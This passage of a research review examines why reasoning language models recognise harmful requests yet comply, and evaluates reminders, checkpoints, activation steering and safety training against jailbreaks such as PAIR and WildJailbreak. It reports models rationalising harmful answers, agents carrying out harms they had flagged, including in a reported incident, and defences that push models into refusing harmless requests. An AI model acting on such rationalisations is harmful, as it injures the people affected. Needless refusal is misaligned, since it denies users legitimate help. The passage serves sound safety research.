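| Qwen3-32B | 36.9% | 59.0% | 4.2% |

The labels are reasonably reliable. Two human experts classified a smaller sample, and their labels correlated with the language model's at 0.83 to 0.89. Most disagreements were over borderline cases.

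Only benign reframing closely matches what Yong and Bach describe. In the more common warning type, the model still treats the request as dangerous but applies the wrong rule about what to do next. More reflection on whether the request is harmful would not correct this mistake, because the model has already judged it harmful.

The 80% figure covers only unsafe answers, so it can't show whether noticing harm makes a model less likely to comply. Models also notice the risk in many requests that they refuse. Suppose a model notices the risk in 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and gives unsafe answers to 240 of them (27%). It misses the risk in the other 100 and gives unsafe answers to 60 of them (60%). The model then noticed the risk in 240 of the 300 cases where it answered unsafely, or 80%, yet it is less than half as likely to give an unsafe answer when it notices the risk. If noticing the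 risk causes this difference, an attacker who stopped the model from noticing the risk could raise the number of unsafe answers from 300 to about 600.

Suppressing a model's self-critique could work as an attack even if most existing failures have another cause. To measure how many more failures it would cause, researchers would need to compare how often a model refuses harmful requests when it recognises the harm and when it doesn't. They would then need to prevent recognition experimentally, because the requests whose harm a model misses may be unusual in other ways.

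### Recognition when asked and when acting

Claims that a model recognises harm often rest on asking it directly. When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models they tested to classify each harmful request, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. This shows that the models can judge harm, but not that they do so while answering.

*SEAM* (2026) compared what agents said they would do with what they did when operating a computer, reading emails and web pages and filling in forms. Each harmful task had a harmless counterpart. The agents were first shown the pages of a task and asked what they would do. With reasoning switched on, they chose to stop on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. Without reasoning, they chose to stop on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks but also on 38% to 44% of the harmless ones. Reasoning made them much better at telling the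 two apart. But when they acted, they still carried out many of the harms they had flagged.

*SEAM* also asked the agents for a judgement when they were about to confirm an action. They chose to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact that made the task harmful was on the record in front of them, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it several screens earlier in an email. Putting the fact on the current record also reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points. Many of these agents apparently didn't combine the relevant facts when it mattered, so they failed to evaluate the harm at that point rather than recognising it and going ahead anyway. Prompting a fresh check before an irreversible step might therefore help, even in a model that already gives the right judgement when asked.

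The two kinds of failure also occur side by side in more capable models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute that involved Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it carried out an attack included explicit reasoning about harm. Models that reasoned about harm often also stated that the targets were only simulated, which resembles the innocent assumptions in Yong and Bach's traces. But every model also had many runs in which it attacked without considering real-world harm in its written reasoning. The models may have evaluated harm in their activations without writing it down, but cases where a model overrode its own judgement of harm clearly can't account for all the failures.

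### Altered models and a request to reflect

If a model can still judge harm but doesn't use that judgement, asking it to reflect before answering might restore its refusals. *Behind Harmful Compliance* tested this on two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after removing their refusals in three ways. One version was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, one was trained on examples of harmful answers, and one had its weights edited to remove a refusal direction. All three versions gave very harmful answers when asked directly.

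The table shows how another language model rated the harmfulness of the answers, from 1 to 5, with and without an instruction to reflect on safety first.

| Model | Training that removed refusals | Direct request | After reflection | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Examples | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
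| Llama-3.1-8B | Examples | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

In the versions with edited weights, reflection lowered the score moderately in Qwen and more in Llama.

The paper's explanation is that reflection works only in models that can still recognise harm. This is based on a separate test in which the researchers asked the altered models whether each request broke a safety policy, whether a safe assistant should refuse it and whether it was a request for practical help with something harmful. The versions trained by reinforcement learning judged the requests about as well as the original models, while those trained on examples judged them much worse.

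This test makes the mismatch in Llama clearer. Training on examples had badly damaged its judgement of harm, yet reflection lowered its score slightly more than it lowered the score of the version whose judgement had survived. The paper describes both models trained on examples as unresponsive to reflection, but this is true of only one of them.

Loss of ability might explain the odd result. Training on examples reduced Llama's accuracy on school word problems from 76.9% to 2.4%, and its score on a programming test from 68.3% to zero. Qwen lost far less, falling from 83.8% to 74.6% on the word problems. A damaged model given an unfamiliar instruction might write something confused, which a judge would rate as less harmful even if the model had not recognised any harm. The average scores can't distinguish confused answers from real refusals. Each version was also trained only once, and the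 two training methods differed in more than their use of rewards or examples, so even the Qwen contrast needs repeating.

Still, the fall from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen is good evidence that reflection can matter. These are chat models without reasoning traces, so when asked directly, they complied without first writing an evaluation that could be overridden. The request to reflect added that evaluation. But it may also have made the model more cautious about everything, which the reflection test couldn't detect because it included no harmless requests.

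Reinforcement learning had also made the models accept impossible requests. When asked about things that don't exist, the altered Llama model invented information 97% of the time, compared with 16% for the original. Further training to admit when it could not fulfil a request reduced this to 2% but left the model about as willing to help with harmful requests. It had evidently learned a broad habit of accepting requests, and this training removed only part of it.

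A similar reminder failed in a reasoning model. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow written rules, including one against causing harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests written in a particular style. Halfway through this training, the versions that had learned the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a version that had not. By the end, the difference had almost disappeared.

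The versions that had learned the rules didn't appear to have forgotten them. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the trace contained an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because the weapon was small. The version without this training produced such an argument before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. Teaching a model rules about harm had thus led it, in many cases, to evaluate a request badly where it would otherwise not have evaluated it at all. Khursheed and colleagues tried restating the rules in the model's instructions and at the start of its trace, but neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level.

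The two studies' results may differ because of how the models were trained, as well as because the studies used different models and a reminder of the rules differs somewhat from a request to evaluate harm. The altered Qwen model had learned to give harmful answers without writing any reasoning first, so a request to reflect moved it away from that learned pattern. GPT-OSS-20B wrote a reasoning trace before every answer during its training, and the rewards for harmful answers also reinforced the reasoning that led to them. Asking such a model to think about its rules may only prompt it to produce more reasoning that justifies breaking them.

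## Defences that prompt or steer a model to reflect

Reminding GPT-OSS-20B of its rules did little once training had rewarded it for breaking them. Models whose safety training is intact respond much better to reminders. Researchers have used this to build several defences that work while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. The simplest adds a reminder around the user's request. Others write a sentence about safety at the start of the reasoning trace, insert a reminder partway through it, make the model check its own text at regular intervals, or steer its activations.

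### A primer at the start of the trace

In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) began the reasoning traces of five distilled DeepSeek models with "Let's think about safety first" and let the models continue. They also trained models to write this sentence themselves. The table compares traces that begin with the supplied sentence with normal traces and empty ones, for three of the models. Harmfulness is the average score on two sets of harmful requests, and accuracy is the average on three tests of mathematics and science.

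| Model | Harmfulness: normal | Primer | Empty | Accuracy: normal | Primer | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 45.3 | 18.5 | 4.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 47.3 |
| 8B | 36.8 | 15.3 | 4.1 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 57.2 |
| 32B | 25.9 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 55.2 |

The primer more than halved harmfulness and barely affected accuracy. Leaving the reasoning trace empty was even safer, as Jiang and colleagues had found, but the primer has the advantage of still letting the model reason.

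When the researchers put a similar sentence at the end of the trace instead of early in it, harmfulness was 30.4 points higher in the 7-billion-parameter model and 18.1 points higher in the 8-billion one. This fits the strong influence of opening sentences in distilled models. But the researchers tested only 60 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so they couldn't measure how often the early primer caused needless refusals.

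### Reminders partway through the trace

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasoningGuard* that inserting a reminder at the very start of a model's trace can cause many needless refusals. They tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based DeepSeek model on XSTest and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The two F1 scores they report were 0.37 and 0.56 with the reminder at the very start, and 0.89 and 0.81 with it at the point where the model moved from restating the request to working on it. The model was about as safe on harmful requests with either placement. Their method locates this transition from the model's attention, then samples several continuations and keeps the one that attends most to the reminder.

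Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, chose the moment by how sure the model was of its next token. Their method, SafeRemind, measures this with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over every token the model could write next, and *p* is each token's probability. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20. SafeRemind inserts its reminder when the entropy at the start of a paragraph is low, which means the model is confident about what to write next. Kim and colleagues argue that a confident model has settled on a course and needs a chance to reconsider.

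The evidence for this timing is thin. In 87 traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, entropy averaged 1.30 before paragraphs that questioned the request's safety and 1.47 before other paragraphs. Kim and colleagues describe such questions as nearly absent from unsafe responses, but they counted 23 in 38 unsafe traces and 69 in 49 safe ones.

The reminder itself raised the share of safe answers to 100 harmful requests from 53% to 90%, but it also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 4.4% to 19.2%. The 19.2% figure may be too high, because the count treats any answer containing a word such as "illegal" as a refusal. Always inserting the reminder in the trace made every answer to the harmful requests safe, but raised needless refusals to 31.6% and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.4% to 79.6%. With selective insertion, accuracy was 86.2%. The comparison has no condition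 that inserts reminders equally often at random moments, so the advantage of selective insertion may come only from interrupting less often, and not from the use of confidence.

### Checkpoints that act on the model's verdict

A model given a reminder can identify the harm and still comply. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) avoids this by having software act on the model's judgement. The software pauses a chat model every 32 tokens and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "harmless" and "harmful" as descriptions of the text so far. If "harmful" is more likely, the software deletes the text back to the last checkpoint that passed, and the model generates again from there.

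On one set of harmful requests, a single check lowered the attack success rate of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B from 77.5% to 11.1%, and checking until the end of the response lowered it to 5.9%. The rate for the base version, which had no extensive safety training, fell from 89.4% to 5.5%, so that model could evidently judge harm without having learned to refuse.

The checks catch only what the model recognises as harmful. An attack that disguises requests as program code succeeded against the chat model 96.4% of the time without checks and 60.5% of the time with them. The checks also slow the model down, though a small network that predicts how many checks each prompt needs reduced the delay. Phan and colleagues measured usefulness on mathematics, science, general knowledge and summarising. Few of those tasks sound dangerous, so they barely test whether the checks make the model refuse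 harmless requests.

### How Self-Guard steers

*Self-Guard* combines a reminder with activation steering. The reminder appears in the model's system instructions and again at the end of the user's message. It tells the model to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. It is meant to prompt the model to examine the request, although it never tells it to do so.

The researchers then measured how the reminder changes the model's activations. They ran 1,000 harmful requests with and without it, recorded the activation at the last token of each input, and subtracted the averages:

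*v* = *μ*(with reminder) − *μ*(without reminder)

While the model answers, the method keeps the reminder in the prompt and adds a multiple of this average shift:

*h*″ = *h*′ + *λv*

Here *h*′ is the activation with the reminder present, *λ* is the steering strength and *h*″ is the steered activation. Steering pushes the activation further in the direction that the reminder moves activations on average.

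The paper calls *v* a direction of safety reflection, but the researchers measured it before the model had written anything. It therefore contains whatever the reminder had changed by that point, which could be a stronger recognition of harm, a stronger tendency to refuse or the presence of three extra sentences. They didn't compare it with a refusal direction or with the shift an unrelated reminder would cause.

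### What the steering adds to the reminder

The tests used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on. The baselines were three defences that retrain the model, the steering method AlphaSteer, ReasoningGuard, and the reminder without steering. The paper calls this last baseline Self-Reminder, after a 2023 method by Xie and colleagues. The table shows attack success rates for the smallest model.

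| Test | No defence | Reminder alone | Reminder and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 40.8% | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| SORRY-Bench | 53.2% | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| PAIR | 53.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 44.3% | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| FORTRESS | 52.0% | 24.4% | 17.4% |

The reminder alone provides 76% to 92% of the improvement on these tests. On PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the model's answers, the reminder accounts for 46 of the 50 points of improvement. In the 14-billion-parameter model, PAIR succeeded 1% of the time with or without steering. A reminder also needs no access to activations, so developers building products on a closed model can use one.

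Steering did help on HarmBench, where it cut the smallest model's remaining failures by more than half. It also didn't harm ordinary reasoning, as MATH-500 accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 89.6% for the undefended model. But ReasoningGuard, which doesn't steer activations, did better than Self-Guard on HarmBench in the two larger models.

For needless refusals, the paper reports an XSTest F1 score of 0.861 without a defence, 0.925 with the reminder and 0.893 with steering added. These scores are hard to interpret because they also cover XSTest's 200 harmful prompts. If refusing a harmful prompt counts as a success, the formula is

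F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of harmful prompts refused, *b* the number of harmless prompts refused and *c* the number of harmful prompts answered. Suppose an undefended model refuses 150 harmful prompts and 5 of the 250 harmless ones. Its score is 300/355, or 0.85. If a defence makes it refuse 190 harmful prompts and 25 harmless ones, the score rises to 380/415, or 0.92, although it now refuses five times as many harmless prompts.

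The higher score with the reminder therefore doesn't show that harmless requests were unaffected. The drop after steering probably reflects more needless refusals. The other explanation, that the steered model answered more of the harmful prompts, would be surprising given how it behaved on the other tests.

### Counting words to measure awareness

*Self-Guard* explains its results in terms of the awareness-compliance gap, where a model recognises that a request is harmful but still complies. The researchers counted a model as aware of harm if its trace contained a word or phrase from a list that includes "harmful", "illegal" and "misleading". They compared the share of such traces with the share of requests the model did not fulfil. With the reminder alone, nearly all traces contained a listed word or phrase, but the model still complied with some requests, and steering narrowed this gap.

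A model can write these words without recognising any harm, particularly because "harmful" and "misleading" both appear in the reminder. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a blog post promoting an essential oil as a treatment for schizophrenia. Given the reminder, the model writes that it must not spread harmful or misleading information, nearly repeating its instructions, and then writes the post. The count would also include traces in which the model called a request "not harmful" or a calculation "incorrect".

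Two people checked samples of the keywords in context, and their labels agreed closely. This shows that they labelled consistently, but not how often the keywords correctly identified awareness. A useful control would count the same words in traces for harmless requests, with and without the reminder. If the reminder made the words almost as common there as in traces for harmful requests, most of the measured awareness would be the model repeating the reminder's wording.

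Steering also narrows the gap only modestly. If every trace contained a listed word, the gap would equal the attack success rate, and steering would have narrowed it in the 14-billion-parameter model from 6.3 to 4.8 points on WildJailbreak and from 18.2 to 13.0 on SORRY-Bench.

The researchers also measured how likely the model was to write a refusal word immediately after one of the awareness words. Steering raised this probability in all three models. However, their list of refusal words includes "so" and "therefore", which can introduce an excuse for complying as easily as a refusal.

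### Harder prompts and harmless ones

Ri and colleagues tested three of these defences on the models and prompts from their other experiments. Each cell of the table shows the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate, both in per cent.

| Model | Undefended | Primer at the start | SafeRemind | Periodic checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 |
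| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 38.0 / 43.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 32.7 / 70.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 29.8 / 42.7 |

No defence lowered both attack success and over-refusal in any model. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, periodic checkpoints cut attack success from 70.6% to 38.0% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 43.5%. Over-refusal would be lower for ordinary users, because the harmless test prompts were chosen to provoke refusals.

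Random refusal is a useful baseline for judging these trade-offs. To cut Olmo's attack success to 38.0%, a defence that refused prompts at random would have to refuse 46% of those the model would otherwise answer. Refusing harmless prompts at the same rate would raise over-refusal to 57.6%. The checkpoints raised it to only 43.5%, so they singled out harmful prompts to some extent. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the same calculation predicts over-refusal of 57.5%, but the actual rate was 70.6%. With any of the three defences, that model refused a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

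Ri and colleagues' versions of two defences differ from the originals. Their SafeRemind used a shorter reminder and could insert it up to three times instead of once. Their checkpoints ran at most four times per prompt and only inside the reasoning trace, whereas Phan and colleagues checked the response. If the four checks ran at the first opportunities, they covered only the first 128 tokens, where the model may still have been restating the request. That could explain why the checks had no effect on Qwen3-8B. The model could also have judged its own harmful text to be harmless.

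Ri and colleagues also repeated their count of switches between refusing and complying in the traces for each defence and model. They counted all switches and, separately, those that significantly affected the answer. The number fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons. On Olmo, periodic checkpoints reduced switches from 1.43 to 0.48 per trace. Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences suppress deliberation that was already rare.

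The drop in switches is weaker evidence than the refusal rates. A model that recognises a harmful request in its first sentence has no reason to change course later, so better judgement could also reduce the number of switches. The checkpoints reduce it almost automatically, because they delete passages the model judges harmful and keep its verdicts out of the final trace. Much of the reflection this defence adds is therefore not counted.

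### Reflection or a bias towards refusal

If these defences improved reflection, models should refuse more harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. Phi-4-Reasoning did nearly the opposite, which suggests a general bias towards refusal. The results for Olmo are more ambiguous. A model that only became warier of suspicious wording would also do better than random refusal, because harmful prompts contain more such wording.

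A fairer comparison would test the reminder against a model deliberately biased towards refusal. Researchers could add a refusal direction to the same model at several strengths and record the attack success and over-refusal rates at each. If the reminder achieved a lower over-refusal rate at the same attack success rate, it would be doing more than making the model more cautious.

SafeRemind's fixed reminder includes a question about whether the request is harmful, a list of forbidden topics and an order not to respond to them. When Kim and colleagues had the model write its own reminder for each request instead, only 68% of its answers were safe, compared with 90% for the fixed reminder. They blame the vague tone of the model's own reminders. The result also suggests that the order to refuse accounts for much of the fixed reminder's effect, since a reminder about the particular request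 should prompt reflection at least as well.

The order can't be essential, though, because Ri and colleagues' version more than halved attack success on Olmo with only a suggestion to think again and a question about harm. Asking a question may itself bias a model towards refusal, because a trace that mentions possible harm is more likely to continue with reasons to refuse. Researchers could test this by inserting a neutral sentence of the same length at the same point. They could also keep the question, replace the evaluation that follows it and see whether the answer changes.

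In a related comparison, Jeung and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model to open with different sentences. The version that opened by calling the request harmful had a harmfulness score of 2.7, compared with 7.7 for the one that opened by raising safety in general. But the first version's accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.6%, compared with 84.0% for the second, partly because it refused harmless mathematics problems. A weaker bias towards refusal would be harder to detect, because it would show up only on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

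### Attackers who know the defence

These defences use fixed and often published wording, so an attacker could tailor a request to the reminder or to the question asked at a checkpoint. None of the papers on *Self-Guard*, SafePath's primer, SafeRemind or periodic checkpoints reports testing an attack designed to defeat the defence. Ri and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts, so they didn't test this either.

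Kim and colleagues created all their attack prompts against an undefended model and then reused them on the defended one. SafeRemind raised the share of safe answers under PAIR from 68% to 91%, but PAIR could not adapt its prompts to the reminder. *Self-Guard* generated PAIR prompts separately for each model but did not report whether the defence was active during generation.

PAIR can adapt without knowing about a defence, because it rewrites its prompt after each answer. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 26.3% and 27.5% of 80 requests against models trained to write the safety primer, with at most three rounds of rewriting. Against the undefended models, it succeeded on 95.0% and 66.3%. An attacker with more attempts, or one who knew the primer's wording, might do better.

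Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without the reminder, the checkpoints or the steering, so they don't need a clever prompt to get around these defences. *Self-Guard* also warns that they could reverse its steering to push the model away from safe behaviour, but it reports no test of this. We can't infer how much harm this would do from the benefit of steering towards safety, particularly as Chang and colleagues found reflection on arithmetic easier to suppress than to induce. Even if reversing the steering made a model comply with harmful requests, researchers would still have to show that it had suppressed reflection and not just the tendency to refuse.

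## Training models to reflect on safety

Safety training puts the defence into the model's weights, so unlike a reminder or a checkpoint, it needs no extra text or software. Several methods train models to examine requests in their reasoning traces. The methods differ in where the example traces come from and what the training rewards. These differences affect how much safety a model would lose if an attacker suppressed its reflection.

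### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. Developers put a written safety policy in the model's prompt and have the model reason about it before answering. Another model, also given the policy, scores the outputs, and the developers keep the best ones. They then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the examples they kept, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning.

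OpenAI later used this method to train GPT-OSS, which may explain why GPT-OSS-20B complied more often without its reasoning.

### Curated examples

STAR-1, a dataset from 2025, applies the same idea on a small scale. DeepSeek-R1, given safety instructions in its prompt, reasoned about requests, and filtering reduced the results to 1,000 examples for smaller models to imitate. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, so it trains a model to write both the reasoning trace and the refusal, whether or not the refusal depends on the trace.

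Other methods target particular parts of the trace. SafeKey adds training objectives for the key sentence in which a model identifies a request as unsafe. R1-ACT trains on traces with an explicit step for assessing harm. RAPO trains on pairs of traces, favouring the one whose amount of safety analysis better matches the risk of the request.

A much simpler method, DirectRefusal, trains models on short standard refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that this can restore refusals but may substantially weaken reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared it with STAR-1 on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. DirectRefusal cut harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 36.1% to 5.8%, but raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 1.2% to 61.6%. STAR-1 cut harmful responses to 7.7% and raised refusals of harmless prompts to only 10.8%. The two datasets differ in more than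 their reasoning traces, so the traces may not explain all of the difference in results.

Training a model to imitate safety reasoning can also make it less safe. Along with their tests of empty traces, Jiang and colleagues released a training set of traces from a larger model. When Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on this set, the share of harmful responses on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 41.2%.

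### The model's own traces

Lee and colleagues propose ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own responses instead of reasoning traces from other models. They assume that a model which complies with harmful requests can often still recognise the harm. For harmful prompts, they tell a frozen copy of the model that the prompt is harmful, instruct it to refuse, and record its reasoning and answer. For harmless prompts, they let it respond normally. They filter out unsafe responses with a safety classifier, then fine-tune the model on the rest, with the instruction to refuse removed from the prompts.

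Their case for this method rests on how far the training examples depart from what the model would write anyway. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. If *p* is the model's own distribution of responses and *r* is any distribution of responses that pass the classifier, then

KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log *α* + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺)

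Here *α* is the share of the model's own responses that pass, and *p*⁺ is the distribution of the passing responses. Filtering makes the first term unavoidable. The second term is zero only if the training examples are distributed as *p*⁺.

Suppose a model gives an unsafe response half the time, safe response A 30% of the time and safe response B 20% of the time. Its safe responses are then 60% A and 40% B, and a model trained to match them would have a KL divergence of −log 0.5, or 0.69, from the original. Matching an equally safe teacher that writes A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time would raise the divergence to 1.24. ThinkSafe also instructs the model to refuse, which shifts its responses, so it stays closer to the original model than a teacher would only if that shift is small enough. Staying closer should help preserve the model's other abilities, but it doesn't improve the reflection.

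In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, ThinkSafe lowered harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 36.1% to 9.6% and on WildJailbreak from 51.1% to 29.2%. Needless refusals on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 2.0%, and average reasoning accuracy fell from 64.9% to 64.4%.

The method's weakness is that the instruction already states that the request is harmful, so the frozen copy only has to explain why it should refuse. A model that imitates these traces might learn to justify refusals it has already decided on. The harmless examples do require the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model could do that before the trace begins.

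### STAR-S step by step

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, train a model to recover from bad reasoning. (The method is separate from STAR-1, despite the name.) Each round has five steps:

1. The original model responds to a request without any safety rules, which often produces harmful reasoning. The researchers cut out a segment of this reasoning to use as a flawed prefix, though for some requests they leave the prefix empty.
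2. They add safety rules and general rules about being helpful to the prompt, put the flawed prefix at the start of the model's output and let the model continue.
3. If the model still fails to refuse a harmful request, they try again with a hint that the request is harmful and the prefix may be flawed.
4. A safety classifier keeps the examples in which the model refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one.
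5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these examples without the rules or the hint. The trained model then generates the examples for the next round.

For example, a user might ask for help forging a prescription. The flawed prefix might begin to list what a prescription contains. In the corrected trace, the model then writes that a forged prescription could put dangerous drugs in the wrong hands, consults the rules and refuses.

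The training minimises the average of

−log *p*(*z*, *y* | *x*, *ẑ*)

where *x* is the request, *ẑ* the flawed prefix, *z* the corrected reasoning and *y* the answer. Because *ẑ* is to the right of the bar, the model reads the flawed prefix but gets no reward for writing it. If the prefix has 100 tokens and the correction and answer have 300, only those 300 count.

The researchers used 5,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak and 1,000 general ones. After two rounds, the average share of safe responses on six sets of jailbreak prompts rose from 21.9% to 93.6% for a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. Giving the untrained model the rules in its prompt reached 84.4%. For Qwen3-14B, the average rose from 20.8% to 95.8%. (One of the paper's tables prints 94.15%, but the six scores in it average 95.8%.)

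Removing either the hints or the flawed prefixes made the trained model less safe, so practice at recovery seems to help. But when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on reasoning that the larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had written under the same rules, the models reached 92.9% and 91.5%. For the DeepSeek model, training on the larger model's reasoning worked almost as well as learning to correct its own mistakes.

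The trained models refused 11.6% and 14.1% of prompts on tests of needless refusal. Without the general rules, these rates rose to 15.9% and 18.7%, and the models were no safer. The training also carried over to tool-use tasks, although all the training examples were single exchanges. Qwen3-14B's safety score on these tasks rose from 41.6% to 71.0%.

### Correcting the failed step and rewarding recovery

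Mao and colleagues designed Chain-of-Guardrail to correct the failure they had measured, in which a model identifies a risk and then overrides that judgement. One version keeps the part of the trace where the model identifies the risk and rewrites the rest. The other keeps the whole flawed trace and adds a self-check at the end. As in STAR-S, the training does not reward the flawed reasoning before the check.

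Leaving out the reward for flawed reasoning made Qwen3-8B more resistant to jailbreaks, apparently because models trained on their own mistakes learn to repeat them as well as correct them. The self-check version lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 38.8% to 8.0%, but only to 22.4% when the researchers also rewarded the flawed reasoning. Under the PAIR attack, the rate was 26.8% without the reward and 59.8% with it.

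Chain-of-Guardrail also preserved ability better than SafeKey. Average accuracy on four mathematics, science and programming tests was 81.3% before training, 80.8% after the self-check version of Chain-of-Guardrail and 73.5% after SafeKey. However, SafeKey was safer against PAIR, with 13.2% attack success. The comparison includes no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it can't show whether either method made Qwen3-8B refuse more of those.

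Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, use reinforcement learning instead of example corrections. Their method, RECAP, starts some traces with unsafe reasoning on harmful requests and others with overcautious reasoning on harmless ones. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model scores badly if it follows the opening it was given. Unlike most of the other methods, RECAP gives the model practice at correcting both unsafe and overcautious reasoning.

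On the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based DeepSeek model, RECAP raised the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 24.4% to 88.8%, compared with 72.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The helpfulness score on harmless XSTest prompts rose slightly with RECAP, from 90.4 to 91.9, but fell to 78.0 with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers started the traces with sound reasoning instead, the model became less safe than after ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because it could earn the reward just by continuing that reasoning.

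### How little data can be enough

Some repairs need few examples. Yong and Bach added 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples that had made s1.1 comply with harmful requests. After they retrained the 7-billion-parameter version on this mixture, its attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and it reasoned as well as before.

Training on more of the same safety data helps only a little. On WildJailbreak, a Llama model trained with 50 safety examples had an attack success rate of 24.6%, compared with 21.4% for one trained on the whole of STAR-1. Yong and Bach conclude that training needs adversarial examples as well as plainly harmful requests.

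To find the most useful training examples, Yin and colleagues measured how far the model's internal refusal signal drops just before it answers. If the signal is 0.9 during most of the reasoning trace and 0.2 at the end, the example scores 0.7. They fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models on the 700 highest-scoring examples, 1.7% of the usual set of about 40,000. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Training on all the examples lowered it to 2.5% and 1.0%.

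On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time against both models after the smaller training run, compared with 2.0% and 1.0% after the full one. The researchers compared their selection with larger sets chosen in other ways, but not with 700 random examples. Since 50 examples were enough to restore most refusals in s1.1, a random sample might have done nearly as well.

A small amount of training was enough to repair the models, which suggests that they already had most of what they needed to refuse. Fifty examples probably didn't teach a model to judge harm from scratch. They could more easily have taught it to act on a judgement it could already make, or simply made it more reluctant to comply.

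### Why STAR-1 looks better on some tests than others

The results of the same training can vary widely between tests. In the *Self-Guard* experiments, STAR-1 lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench from 35.5% to 0.5%. The model's F1 score on XSTest rose from 0.831 to 0.884, which suggests that it also handled harmless requests better. But Ri and colleagues found that STAR-1 lowered attack success from 86.9% to 41.0% and raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%.

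HarmBench consists of standard harmful requests, much like those in STAR-1's training data, whereas Ri and colleagues used mostly jailbreak-style prompts. STAR-1 also did worse on harder prompts in the *Self-Guard* tests, where 13.0% of WildJailbreak attacks and 25.6% of FORTRESS attacks succeeded.

The tests on harmless requests used different prompts and different measures. Ri and colleagues measured over-refusal directly. The F1 score is a less direct measure because it can rise even if a model refuses more harmless prompts.

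Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and refuses if the score reaches a threshold. Plainly harmful requests score 5 to 9, disguised harmful ones 2 to 6, ordinary harmless ones 0 or 1, and harmless ones that sound dangerous 2 to 5. If training lowers the threshold from 7 to 4, the model will refuse every plainly harmful request and still answer every ordinary one, so it will look strictly better on a test that contains only those two kinds. On a test of the other two kinds, it will refuse many more requests, both harmful and harmless, although its ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

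### A lower threshold or better judgement?

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. If the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

*d* = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful requests refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests refused)

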